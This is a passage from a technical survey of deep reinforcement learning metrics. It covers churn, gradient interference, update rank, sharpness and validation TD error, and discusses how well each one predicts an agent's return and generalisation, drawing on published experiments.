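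Outdated weights probably don't explain why the agent did worse, because a delay of 120,000 frames is negligible in a run of 200 million. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn is in some ways a better form of exploration than random actions. The next ordinary move often undoes a random one, whereas a changed policy keeps acting on its new preference until the next update. Churn also tends to try actions that are nearly the best, which is safer in games where a bad move is fatal.

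However, the agent got most of the benefit with far less churn, when it chose its actions using a separate copy of the network that was refreshed at least every 1,000 updates or so. Churn beyond a modest level may therefore add little exploration, and any harm it does to learning could outweigh the gain. All of these returns were measured on the games the agents trained on.

### The chain effect

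Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, studied the harm. For a small update on one state, they approximate the value churn in another state as

value churn ≈ learning rate × inner product of the two states' gradients × TD error

The inner product is the interference between the two states, which is itself a metric. In the formula, churn depends on the network's gradients and on the TD error, which reflects how much the network still has to learn.

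Churn from one update then affects later ones. In DQN, a changed value can flip the preferred action, and it can also alter later targets, which use the highest value in the next state. In methods such as SAC, which have a separate policy network, value churn alters the direction of the policy's updates, and policy churn alters the actions used in the value network's targets. Tang and Berseth call this feedback the *chain effect*. They derive the extra terms that churn adds to each update, but do not prove how large these become over a long run. In PPO, churn can also push action probabilities past the clipping limit in states outside the batch, the same weakness that Moalla and colleagues found in collapsing agents.

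Their remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty on a second batch:

loss = usual loss on the training batch + λ × average of (current value − value one update earlier)² on the second batch

A similar penalty on the policy network reduces policy churn. CHAIN compares the current network with the previous one because the ideal comparison, with the network after the coming update, is not yet possible.

On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, CHAIN reduced the churn of Double DQN and clearly raised its returns, most of all in Asterix and Seaquest. This need not contradict the exploration argument, because these agents still took random actions 10% of the time at the end of training, ten times as often as those of Schaul and colleagues, and CHAIN does not eliminate churn.

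The gains were largest with bigger PPO networks, which normally increase churn and often hurt performance. The table shows final returns on simulated robots, averaged over six runs of 10 million steps.

| Agent | Ant | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard network | 2,238 | 1,620 | 3,317 |
| PPO, four times wider | 3,014 | 2,998 | 3,795 |
| PPO with CHAIN, four times wider | 4,917 | 4,831 | 4,668 |

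The standard errors range from about 110 to 270, so the gains from CHAIN are well outside the noise.

It is less clear that these gains come from breaking the loop between the policy and value networks. Tang and Berseth also tried CHAIN on IQL, an offline method that has no such loop because its value network learns without using the policy. Penalising policy churn still raised the average score in five of six maze tasks, as did penalising value churn. Most of these increases are about the size of their combined standard error or smaller, so they could be noise. If they are real, CHAIN helps IQL for some other reason.

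### Less churn, worse return

Lowering the learning rate is a simpler way to reduce churn, because churn is proportional to the learning rate in the formula. Tang and Berseth tried this with Double DQN and with TD3, a relative of SAC. The table shows average final returns over six runs.

| Learning rate | TD3, Walker2d | TD3, Ant | Double DQN, Asterix | Double DQN, Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
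| Default | 4,059 | 3,069 | 15.05 | 49.21 |
| Half | 2,775 | 2,409 | 19.26 | 55.83 |
| One tenth | 1,314 | 1,024 | 16.20 | 49.20 |

TD3 performed much worse as the learning rate fell, but Double DQN performed best at half the default rate. Tang and Berseth conclude that lowering the learning rate does not solve the problem of churn, although their Double DQN results are more favourable to lowering it.

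The TD3 comparison reports returns but not churn. If churn fell with the learning rate, as the formula implies, the agents with the least churn earned the lowest returns. With CHAIN, agents with less churn usually earned higher returns. Whether high churn predicts higher or lower returns would then depend on which setting differs between the runs.

Churn can also drift during a run, as most metrics do. Tang and Berseth saw policy churn fade during PPO training, and they attribute this to the code they used, which steadily lowers the learning rate.

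### Churn and the rank of the gradient kernel

The inner products in the churn formula form a table with one row and one column per state, known as the *neural tangent kernel*. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses the kernel to connect churn with plasticity loss. If all the off-diagonal entries are zero, an update on one state affects no other state, and the kernel has full rank. As the gradients for different states grow more alike, the off-diagonal entries grow, the rank falls, and an update on one state changes the values of many others. Tang and colleagues argue that this becomes a vicious cycle when tasks keep changing, because the network starts each new task with outputs that earlier updates have distorted.

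The experiments trained a PPO agent on five single levels in a row for each of the 16 ProcGen games, with two million steps per level. In StarPilot, the kernel's rank was unstable and fell overall in plain PPO agents, while the off-diagonal entries rose sharply. With the churn penalty, C-CHAIN, the rank stayed high. This roughly matches the paper's analysis, which shows that the penalty pushes the off-diagonal entries towards zero.

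C-CHAIN had the highest average return of the methods compared in 14 of the 16 games. Its returns across all 16 games added up to 101.8, compared with 55.0 for plain PPO and 70.8 for an agent that started each level with a fresh network. These totals use raw scores, so high-scoring games count for more. StarPilot alone accounts for a quarter of C-CHAIN's gain over plain PPO.

The experiment does not isolate churn as the cause, because the penalty also changes the effective size of the ordinary updates. Tang and colleagues show this by splitting the penalty's gradient into a part that lies along the PPO gradient and a part perpendicular to it. In StarPilot and Chaser, each part helped when used alone, and the perpendicular part, which they link to the kernel, helped more. On sequences of handwritten-digit tasks without reinforcement learning, C-CHAIN beat ordinary training but not two methods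 that limit the weights, so churn may matter less where a network's own estimates do not feed back into its targets.

*Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* (2026) starts from the same link between churn, kernel rank and plasticity loss, but changes the network instead of the loss function. Each layer combines a learned pathway with a fixed one that has no trainable weights.

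### Agreement between separate runs

Churn compares an agent before and after an update. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) instead compares agents from separate training runs that differ only by chance. Its measure is the difference between the agents' action probabilities, averaged over pairs of runs and the states that such agents visit. Two agents could each have almost no churn and still behave quite differently from each other.

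QED makes a policy more random in states where the agent's two value networks disagree, and less random as they converge. This helps because, as in state X, a small difference in values flips a policy that always takes the best action but hardly changes a more random one. If the randomness is proportional to the largest disagreement between two sets of values, the resulting policies provably cannot differ by more than a fixed amount. Across 18 simulated control tasks, QED reduced the difference between runs by up to a factor of a hundred and roughly halved the variance in return, though learning was somewhat slower.

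Hussing and colleagues warn that consistency is meaningless on its own, because an algorithm that always outputs the same policy would be perfectly consistent. Low churn is meaningless on its own for the same reason, since that algorithm would have no churn.

### Churn and unseen levels

Nobody appears to have tested whether churn during training predicts return on unseen levels. Tang and Berseth say they do not know whether churn helps or harms generalisation. The ProcGen results for C-CHAIN do not isolate generalisation, because they average return over the two million steps the agent spends training on each level. The agent's first few episodes on a new level would give some evidence of generalisation, but the average also includes episodes after it has learned from that level.

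Low churn could plausibly go with good generalisation. If the best action is clearly better than the rest in most states, a small change in the weights will not change the agent's choice, and a small change in the scenery may not either. A network whose value estimates have settled also gives the agent steadier targets to learn from.

The arguments against using churn to predict generalisation are at least as strong. The collapsed PPO agents that Moalla and colleagues studied acted the same way in every state, so their churn would be close to zero even though they played no better than chance. An agent that has memorised its training levels would also have small TD errors and therefore little churn. In CoinRun, the agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on the fewest levels made the fewest mistakes in training but the most on new levels. If churn follows the errors that remain in training,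 these agents would probably have the least churn and so appear the healthiest.

Eliminating churn completely would also eliminate generalisation between states, as Tang and colleagues note. With all the off-diagonal entries of the kernel at zero, a network behaves like the corridor agent's table. Their results may show this drawback. On a sequence of MountainCar tasks, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, C-CHAIN learned slowly at first, while plain PPO learned quickly and then collapsed. Tang and colleagues suggest that reducing churn may have slowed the spread of useful exploratory behaviour from one state to others.

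Logging training return alongside churn would identify a collapsed agent by its low return. It would not distinguish an agent that has memorised its training levels from one that has learned the game, because both can have low churn and high training return.

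## Interference, gradient size and curvature

Two agents with low churn and high training return may still differ in how much learning in one state carries over to others. The inner product in the churn formula measures this carry-over, so it is a more natural candidate than churn for predicting performance on unseen levels. Researchers have also borrowed two measurements from work on image classifiers, gradient size and loss curvature, hoping to predict which networks generalise.

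### How learning on one input affects another

The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. Take two inputs, A and B, with losses J(A) and J(B) and gradients g_A and g_B. The interference between them is the inner product g_A · g_B, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Suppose the network trains on B alone with learning rate α:

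change in weights = −α × g_B

change in J(A) ≈ g_A · (change in weights) = −α × (g_A · g_B)

The loss on A falls if the inner product is positive, even though the network did not train on A, and rises if it is negative. The second line treats the loss as linear around the current weights, so it is accurate only for small steps.

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, point out that positive interference from training data to test data means that training improves predictions on unseen data. Because training-dynamics metrics can't use test data, researchers measure interference between training states and have to assume that learning carries over to new states in a similar way.

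### Five measures of interference

"Interference" refers to at least five measurements. In an invented example, a network has two weights and receives two similar-looking states, X and Y. The gradients of its predicted values are (3, 4) for X and (4, 3) for Y. The prediction is 0.5 too high for X and 0.5 too low for Y, so the TD errors (here estimate minus target) are 0.5 and −0.5.

*Function interference* is the inner product of the gradients of the outputs, here 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. It measures how strongly the two predictions move together, regardless of their errors, and it appears in the churn formula. *Loss interference* is the inner product from the derivation above. With a squared TD error and a fixed target, it equals the function interference times both TD errors, or 24 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −6. It is negative because learning on Y raises both predictions, which moves Y's prediction towards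 its target and X's away from its target. *Cosine similarity* divides the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients, so it depends only on their directions. Both value gradients have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure the effect of real updates instead of multiplying gradients. For each step in a sample of stored steps, they make one update from the same starting weights and record how it changes the predicted value of every sampled state. These changes form a matrix, and its *update rank* is the number of singular values larger than a tenth of the largest. The cut-off is given in an appendix to the preprint, *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In a table of values, each update changes only its own entry,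 so the update rank is as high as possible. A network with a single weight would have an update rank of 1. For X and Y, plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.01 give singular values of 0.245 and 0.005, so the update rank is 1 out of a possible 2.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, count only damage:

update interference = max(average change in squared TD error after an update, 0)

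Liu and colleagues measure update interference as the average change in squared error over stored steps. In the example, an update on Y raises the size of X's error from 0.5 to 0.62 and shrinks Y's from 0.5 to 0.375. The squared errors change by +0.134 and −0.109, so the update interference is about 0.0125. Liu and colleagues show that, for small steps, the change in squared error is minus the learning rate times the inner product of the loss gradients. They prefer to measure the change directly because this is more exact and needs no extra gradients.

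| Measure | Value for X and Y | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Function interference | 24 | the two predictions move together |
| Loss interference | −6 | learning on one state reduces the error on the other |
| Cosine similarity of value gradients | 0.96 | the gradients point in similar directions |
| Update rank | 1 of 2 | each update mostly affects its own state |
| Update interference | 0.0125 | the update increased the average error |

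Function interference, cosine similarity and update rank all indicate that the network treats X and Y almost as one state. Loss interference and update interference also indicate that this is currently a mistake. A claim that "high interference" is good or bad for an agent is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which measure was used.

Tang and colleagues treated a high rank of the gradient kernel as a sign of health because it went with a preserved ability to learn new tasks. Lyle and colleagues treat a high rank of the update matrix as a sign of memorising, even though the two matrices contain nearly the same information under plain gradient descent. These interpretations are compatible because the first concerns plasticity and the second concerns generalisation between states, but together they mean that a high rank is not simply good or bad.

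### Agents that uncover images

Bengio and colleagues compared interference in reinforcement learning and ordinary classification on the same two image sets, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The classifiers saw whole images. The agents at first saw only an 8 × 8 pixel window at the centre. At each step they could either move the window in one of four directions, uncovering more of the image, or name one of ten classes. An episode ended with a correct answer or after 20 steps. Each image acted as a level, so the generalisation gap was the difference in performance between training and test images.

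The researchers trained classifiers, Double DQN agents and agents using REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that does not estimate values. They varied network width and depth and used between 20 and 50,000 training images, with at least three runs per setting. They also trained networks on two regression tasks, which predict a number instead of a class. For each group of runs, they computed Pearson's r between the generalisation gap and the function interference. They used the logarithm of the interference when comparing runs with a fixed number of images.

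| Method | All training-set sizes pooled | At a fixed training-set size |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | r above 0.9 | mostly positive |
| Double DQN | negative, too weak for a clear trend | strongly negative once there is enough data |
| REINFORCE | positive, smaller than for classification | mostly weak, with one exception of −0.60 |

Classifiers with high interference had large generalisation gaps, but value-based agents with high interference tended to have small ones. A rule learned from image classifiers, such as "prefer the network with lower interference", would therefore tend to select DQN agents with larger gaps.

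The number of training images could explain much of the pooled correlation of 0.9. The number of images almost entirely determined the gap, with r below −0.91 in every group except the policy-gradient agents, where the correlation was slightly weaker. More images mean a smaller gap, and if they also mean lower interference in a classifier, interference and the gap would correlate strongly without any direct link. Comparing runs with the same number of images removes this confounder, and the difference between classifiers and value-based agents remains. But those runs still differ in network size, which is also a confounder. Larger networks had lower function interference when trained with TD learning and higher interference when trained as classifiers, the same reversal that appears in the correlations with the gap.

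These correlations are also with the gap, not with test return, so a small gap may only reflect weak learning, as it did for agent B. This concern is realistic because, in a separate experiment on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, Bengio and colleagues found that networks with large function interference and inconsistent TD errors earned much less reward.

### Why bootstrapping might discourage sharing

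Bengio and colleagues attribute the inconsistent errors to bootstrapping. Their example has six neighbouring states with no rewards or discounting, and two sets of predictions: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. Apart from the final state, every prediction in both sets differs from the next by 1, so the TD errors have the same average size. In the first set, all the errors have the same sign, and because neighbouring states have similar gradients, an update on one state improves the others too. In the second set, the signs alternate, so an update on one state helps only half of them. In Ms. Pac-Man, networks with higher function interference tended to have TD errors whose signs varied more between neighbouring states (r = 0.71).

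They then measured how an update on one stored step changed the TD error on steps up to 30 before or after it, in three Atari games. When the targets came from an already trained network, the update clearly reduced the error on the nearest steps, roughly ten on either side. With Q-learning the reduction was less than a tenth as large and faded faster, and with two of the optimisers the error rose slightly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the gradients of neighbouring steps became more alike as the training targets relied less on bootstrapping and more on the rewards the agent collected.

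Lyle and colleagues offer a more mathematical explanation. Suppose that every estimate in the corridor is too low by 0.5. With γ at 0.99, the target is too low by 0.495, so the TD error is only 0.005 and the mistake persists for a long time. If the estimates are instead alternately 0.5 too high and 0.5 too low, the TD error is 0.995 and the mistake disappears quickly. In general, a value function is a sum of patterns over the states, and for a table of values under a fixed policy,

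remaining error in a pattern = starting error × exp(−t × (1 − γλ))

where t is training time and λ describes how the pattern changes from one state to the next. It is 1 for a constant pattern and −1 for one that flips sign at every step. With γ at 0.99, the flipping pattern disappears about 200 times as fast as the constant one. Training directly on collected returns corrects every pattern at the same speed.

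A network trained by TD learning fits the abrupt parts of the value function before the smooth parts, which are the ones that carry over to similar states. Lyle and colleagues argue that this early phase teaches the network to treat states separately. They tested this by training networks on rapidly varying targets, then fine-tuning them on a real value function. The fine-tuned networks did badly on states between the ones they had trained on.

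### Update rank and memorising

Lyle and colleagues found that the update rank of DQN agents on Atari started low and had risen significantly after 5 million frames. In games with frequent rewards, the agents ended up updating almost like a lookup table, with an update for one state affecting other states less than it does in a randomly initialised network. Agents trained without any reward, whose targets have no abrupt changes, kept a low update rank throughout.

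The comparison with policy-gradient methods used ProcGen, with only 10 training levels per game and four runs. PPO used one network for both the policy and the value function, while another method, DAAC, used separate networks. DAAC's value network, which learned only from TD errors, had a markedly higher update rank than the other networks in every game, at least early in training, and the policy networks had the lowest. This supports the view that TD learning encourages memorising, but the contrast partly depends on timing, because the policy networks overtook DAAC's value network later in training. The matrices also record changes in values for the value networks but changes in action probabilities for the policy networks.

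Lyle and colleagues then tested agents on unseen levels. If early TD targets teach a network to memorise, a fresh network that only imitates the finished agent should avoid the problem. Igl and colleagues had applied this method, called *distillation*, repeatedly during training. Lyle and colleagues applied it once, at the end, using steps that the PPO agent had stored. The copies scored significantly higher than the originals on the test levels of five games (BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight). Across the benchmark, their generalisation gap was no larger than the originals'. On Atari, copies of DQN agents were more likely than the originals to choose the same action after the researchers added noise to the screen.

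This is some of the little evidence in the field that concerns test return, but it does not show that update rank predicts test return. Distillation changes several things at once, including the stability of the targets, and Lyle and colleagues compare groups of agents instead of correlating update rank with test return across runs. The preprint also reports that the benefit of distillation varied widely between games, and concludes that the relationship between interference and generalisation to new levels depends heavily on how a game generates its levels. On Atari, copies trained to imitate only the relative value of each action had the lowest update rank and still played well, so a network doesn't need a high update rank to succeed on its training game.

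A low update rank isn't sufficient for generalisation. Lyle and colleagues call interference necessary for it, because an agent cannot improve on unseen states unless training changes its behaviour there. But a policy network that has collapsed to a single working feature, like those Moalla and colleagues studied, would have an update rank close to 1 and would play badly everywhere.

### Interference as damage

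Liu and colleagues studied forgetting, not generalisation to new levels. In their introductory example, two rooms have opposite best routes. A DQN agent learns the first room, then moves to the second, and its performance in the first collapses, even though its input always includes the room number.

The main experiment used a variant of DQN that keeps the data-collecting policy fixed for 100 to 400 steps at a time, so that policy changes do not distort the measurement. It included 360 agents trained with target networks and 360 without, on two small tasks (balancing a pole and swinging up a two-part pendulum). The runs differed in buffer size, network width, length of each fixed period and random seed. Each run's interference score is its average update interference over the worst tenth of periods, and its score for *degradation*, the drop from the best performance so far, is calculated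 the same way.

With target networks, interference and degradation correlated strongly. Without them, most agents were so unstable that measuring degradation meant little, because agents that learn nothing cannot get worse by forgetting. Wider networks had both higher interference and more degradation, so network width may explain some of the correlation. In Bengio and colleagues' TD experiments, function interference fell with network size, which is another reason not to treat the two interference measures as interchangeable.

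Liu and colleagues also tried to lower interference by training the network so that several future updates would do little damage. Without target networks, this reduced interference and improved returns on both tasks. Encouraging the gradients of different steps to align, which should have a similar effect according to the two-line derivation, worked less well. They acknowledge that they did not carefully control for exploration or for the data in the buffer, and that factors other than interference also drive degradation. All of these returns are on the training task, and an agent could have low update interference, or low churn, simply because it has memorised its levels.

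### Gradient norm and sharpness

The inner product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and their cosine similarity, so a run can have large interference just because its gradients are large. A gradient's length, called the *gradient norm*, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the gradient (3, 4) has a norm of 5. Most training software can log the norm with almost no extra computation, usually for the whole batch.

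In value-based agents, the gradient of the loss is the TD error times the gradient of the prediction, which makes the gradient norm hard to interpret. The norm can be large because rewards are large, the agent has just discovered something new, or its value estimates are exploding, and it can be small because the agent has learned the game, memorised its levels, or has mostly dead units. The correlation between gradient norm and return can therefore change sign from one task to another.

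*Sharpness* measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The usual measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives (*Conjugate Learning Theory*, 2026). This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. If the loss around its lowest point is ½ × s × (distance)², the sharpness is s. Moving a weight by 0.1 from there raises the loss by 0.005 when s is 1 and by 0.5 when s is 100.

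One argument that flat minima generalise is that training data and test data give slightly different loss surfaces. If the test surface is a slightly shifted copy of the training surface, a network at the bottom of a wide valley will still be near the bottom, while one in a narrow valley may be up the side. A second argument is that weights in a flat region need not be precise, so the network can be described more briefly, and simpler models should overfit less. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) traces this second argument to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. It also credits Keskar and colleagues with influential evidence from 2017 that large-batch training tends to end in sharp minima and small-batch training in flat ones.

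The best-known objection comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017), which showed that changing how the weights express a function can change which of two functions counts as flatter. Suppose a small network multiplies its input by a weight w₁, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second weight w₂. It computes the same output for every input whether w₁ = w₂ = 1 or w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, both settings fit it perfectly, but the sharpness of half the squared loss is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. Two agents could therefore play identically on every level, seen or unseen, and have very different sharpness.

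Sharpness can be a misleading measure even without this trick. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs simple learning problems with smooth, bowl-shaped losses in which flat solutions generalise badly and sharp ones generalise perfectly. Flatness may still accompany good generalisation in many practical cases, but researchers have to check this for each kind of network and task.

### Flatness in reinforcement learning

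Reinforcement learning has no single loss surface to measure, because the targets and the data keep changing. Some researchers therefore study the return as a function of the policy's weights, where a flat *maximum* is desirable.

*Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tracked the sharpness of value networks on MinAtar. In the "edge of stability" pattern, known from classifiers, sharpness climbs during training until it hovers near the highest value at which the learning rate still gives stable steps. For plain gradient descent this limit is 2 divided by the learning rate, so runs could differ in sharpness simply because their learning rates differ. DQN showed the pattern in offline training and more weakly online. C51, a variant that predicts the distribution of returns, did not show it consistently, but high sharpness coincided with difficulties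 in training it. The study leaves the link between sharpness and the agent's performance to future work.

Lyle and colleagues' analysis gives a further reason to doubt that flatness predicts generalisation. They find that TD learning pushes the weights towards flat regions and also discourages the network from sharing what it learns between states. If so, a value network can reach a flat region and still generalise poorly, because a small change in its weights does little damage when the network stores each state's value almost separately.

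The case for flatness is stronger for policies, though it mostly concerns robustness. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call a maximum flat up to radius E if every change to the weights of length E or less leaves the expected return unchanged. They then relate E to Δ, the largest disturbance to the agent's actions that leaves the return unchanged:

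Δ ≤ ‖J‖ × E + terms of order E²

Here J describes how much the policy's average action changes when the weights change. The idea is that a small change in the weights causes a small change in the actions, so a policy that tolerates small weight changes should also tolerate small action changes. As written, however, the inequality only sets an upper limit on the disturbance a policy can withstand, so it doesn't guarantee that a flat policy withstands any particular amount.

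They tested the idea more directly by combining PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, which shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. In a navigation task, ordinary PPO took the shortest path through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while the flatter agent kept a safer distance. On three simulated robots, Lee and Yoon found that flatter agents coped better with altered actions, physics and rewards. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data* (2025) reports a similar benefit from the same optimiser when part of an offline dataset is corrupted, and *Flat-RLVR* (2026) extends the approach to language models. Because these studies change the optimiser, they show that seeking flatness can help, but not that measured sharpness would identify the best agent from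 a set of ordinary runs. In the Atari comparison that Klein and colleagues describe, the agent with the much sharper loss earned more reward.

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to testing a metric. They trained PPO agents to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. An entropy bonus early in training rewarded the agents for keeping their actions random, and it faded to zero after a quarter of the run. There were five levels of the bonus, including none, with ten agents at each level. Training involved no noise in the observations. The researchers then added noise and measured the relative increase in cost:

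loss of robustness = (cost with noise − cost without noise) / cost without noise

The study compared this with two kinds of metric. One is the product of the norms of the policy network's layers, which puts an upper limit on how abruptly its actions can change with the input. The other is the trace of the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the policy's action probabilities are to small changes in the weights and is a proxy for sharpness.

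On the Lorenz system, robustness kept improving as the entropy bonus grew, and the product of norms fell. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, robustness improved up to an intermediate bonus and then worsened, while the product of norms fell and then rose. The Fisher information also tended to reach larger values in less robust agents. Both metrics therefore tracked the reversal on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, which the size of the bonus alone could not have predicted.

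The evidence is still limited. With five bonus levels per system, the comparison is mainly between groups of agents, and it doesn't show whether the metrics would identify the more robust of two agents trained with the same bonus. Like the generalisation gap, the robustness measure can favour a poor controller, because a cost that is already high may show only a small relative increase. Handling noisy observations of a familiar system also differs from handling a new level, where the agent may need to do something it has never done before.

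## Predictors built from held-out data

An agent can memorise its training data and still have internal metrics that look healthy. Two further predictors are meant to avoid this problem by using data the agent did not learn from. The first is the error of the agent's value estimates on stored steps that researchers kept out of training. The second is a separate model, trained on the test scores of many earlier agents, that estimates a new agent's score from its weights alone.

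### Validation TD error

In supervised learning, people check for overfitting by measuring the error on held-out examples. The equivalent for an agent that learns values is the *validation TD error*:

validation TD error = average over held-out steps of (reward + γ × target network's value for the next state − network's estimate)²

Suppose a held-out step goes from B to C in the corridor, and γ is 0.9. If the network's value for moving right from B is 0.6 and the target network's value for the best move from C is 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The step then contributes (0.81 − 0.6)², or about 0.044, to the average. Averaging the same squared error over steps the network has trained on gives the training TD error.

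The held-out steps have to resemble the training data, which keeps changing as the agent improves. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, run a second copy of the task with a different random seed. The current policy occasionally takes a step there, which goes into a separate buffer that the network never trains on. This buffer and the training buffer therefore contain a similar mixture of steps from older and newer policies.

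### Why extra updates hurt

*Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses validation TD error to study why agents often do worse when they make more updates per environment step, a number called the replay ratio. The study trained SAC agents at replay ratios of 1, 3, 9 and 20 on the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated robots and animals. Most of the analysis is of fish-swim, in which a fish must reach a target, because extra updates hurt performance most on that task.

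They tested three other explanations first. An agent that plays badly collects poor data, so they recorded one strong run and trained every agent on the recording, releasing it gradually in the original order. Higher replay ratios still led to lower returns. The result was the same when they shuffled the recording beforehand to keep the mix of states constant during training. This shows that changes in the data can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't rule out changes in the bootstrapped targets, which still moved.

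The third explanation was that the network overestimates the value of actions missing from its data. To test this, they subtracted the average value of the recorded actions from the average value of the actions the policy would choose. This *value gap* was associated with poor returns on some tasks, but on fish-swim it hardly changed while the return fell.

Validation TD error fitted the results on fish-swim much better than training TD error did. It rose with the replay ratio, while training TD error fell except at a ratio of 20. To compare the metrics, Li and colleagues used each one to choose among the four replay ratios at regular points in training, then ranked the chosen agent's return from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Choosing at random would give an average rank of about 2.5.

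| Metric used to choose | Average rank, fish-swim | Average rank, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Value gap | 2.28 ± 0.02 | 1.82 ± 0.04 |
| Bias of the value estimates | 2.22 ± 0.03 | 1.70 ± 0.04 |
| Training TD error | 2.44 ± 0.05 | 1.70 ± 0.05 |
| Validation TD error | 1.36 ± 0.06 | 1.61 ± 0.05 |

Validation TD error is clearly the best metric on fish-swim, but across all seven tasks, including fish-swim, it leads each of the next two metrics by less than one and a half standard errors. If each task counts equally, the average over the other six works out at about 1.65 for validation TD error and 1.58 for training TD error, so validation TD error's whole lead comes from fish-swim, the task the researchers picked out for close study. On two of the other tasks, some replay ratios gave different validation errors but indistinguishable returns.

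Li and colleagues also looked at methods that make high replay ratios workable, such as dropout, penalties on large weights and periodic resets. On several tasks, including fish-swim, the methods with the best returns tended to have low validation TD error. They blame the failures mainly on high validation TD error, but these experiments show only a correlation. They also acknowledge that the apparent overfitting may result from overestimated actions or from unidentified causes.

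### Choosing agents during training

In practice, the metric needs to pick a good agent during training. Training several agents separately for a short time and keeping the one with the lowest validation TD error fails, because TD errors grow with the size of the rewards. An agent that has made no progress receives few rewards and has small errors, so this method would tend to keep the worst agent.

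Li and colleagues' method, AVTD, avoids this by giving all the agents the same data. Five agents, each with a different regulariser (a technique meant to limit overfitting), learn from one shared buffer. At each step of play, the agent with the lowest validation TD error chooses the action, except that 10% of the time a random agent does. After every ten episodes, the method collects one more episode for the held-out set. (The published pseudocode picks the agent with the highest error, but the text makes clear that this is a slip.)

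On 13 simulated control tasks, AVTD had the best average rank of seven methods, 3.15. The best of the five regularisers used alone averaged 3.60, and a version that chose the acting agent by value gap averaged 4.96. Two further comparisons suggest that the held-out data matter. On fish-swim, a version that chose by training TD error consistently picked the agent that overfitted most. On four tasks with agents that differed only in dropout rate, AVTD beat a version that chose at random, so the benefit did not come just from pooling the experience of several agents.

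This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because using the metric to choose regularisers improved return. But on acrobot-swingup, where the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright, AVTD chose a poor regulariser. It also needs five agents' worth of computation.

### What a low error can hide

Validation TD error compares the network's predictions with targets that the network helped to produce, not with correct labels as in classification. If an agent in the corridor has never found the coin, it may value every move at 0. Its TD error is then 0 on every step it has seen and on every held-out step like them, although it has learned nothing.

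In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) worked out how loosely this kind of error is linked to the accuracy of the values. They study the Bellman error, which is the TD error averaged over chance outcomes. The two are equal when the task and policy involve no chance. Value errors in the same direction largely cancel in the Bellman error, as in the corridor with every estimate 0.5 too low, so with γ at 0.99 an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. That range assumes data on every relevant step. If even one is missing, a network can have zero Bellman error on all the data and still have wrong values.

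They then trained networks to estimate the returns of a fixed, expert policy on simulated robots and measured both errors on separate test data. One method minimised the Bellman error directly, and the other trained towards targets from an older copy of the network, as DQN does. On a humanoid robot, with training data from a slightly noisy version of the expert, the first method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.53 and the second had 138. But the first method's values were off by 69% of the average true value, and the second's by only 3%. Choosing the network with the lower Bellman error would therefore have meant choosing the one with much less accurate value estimates.

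The result is limited evidence against AVTD, because Fujimoto and colleagues compared different learning algorithms. When they compared networks trained by the same algorithm, on data from the policy they were evaluating, the two errors correlated strongly. Li and colleagues' agents all used one algorithm and a shared buffer, although that buffer also contained steps from older policies and from the other agents. Validation TD error is therefore more trustworthy for choosing between similar agents on the same data than for comparing numbers across papers. Dividing validation TD error by training TD error would cancel the scale of the rewards, and a larger comparison of metrics includes this ratio.

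Even an accurate validation error is weak evidence of how an agent will perform on new levels, because the held-out steps come from the training task. For an agent trained in the corridor, they would all come from that corridor and none from the mirrored one. An agent that had memorised 100 CoinRun levels could have a low error on held-out steps from those levels and still fail on the next one. Researchers could collect the held-out steps on unseen levels instead, but they would then be running the agent on those levels and could record its return directly. All the evidence from Li and colleagues concerns return on the training task.

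### Batch size, network size and TD-overfitting

Fu and colleagues used validation TD error to study batch size and network size, two settings that researchers change when they have more computing power. They trained agents based on SAC, mostly on simulated humanoids, with value networks from 256 to 4,096 units wide. Larger batches lowered training TD error at every width. But in networks 256 or 512 units wide, larger batches left validation TD error unchanged or raised it. In wider networks, this happened only at larger batch sizes. Fu and colleagues call the effect *TD-overfitting*.

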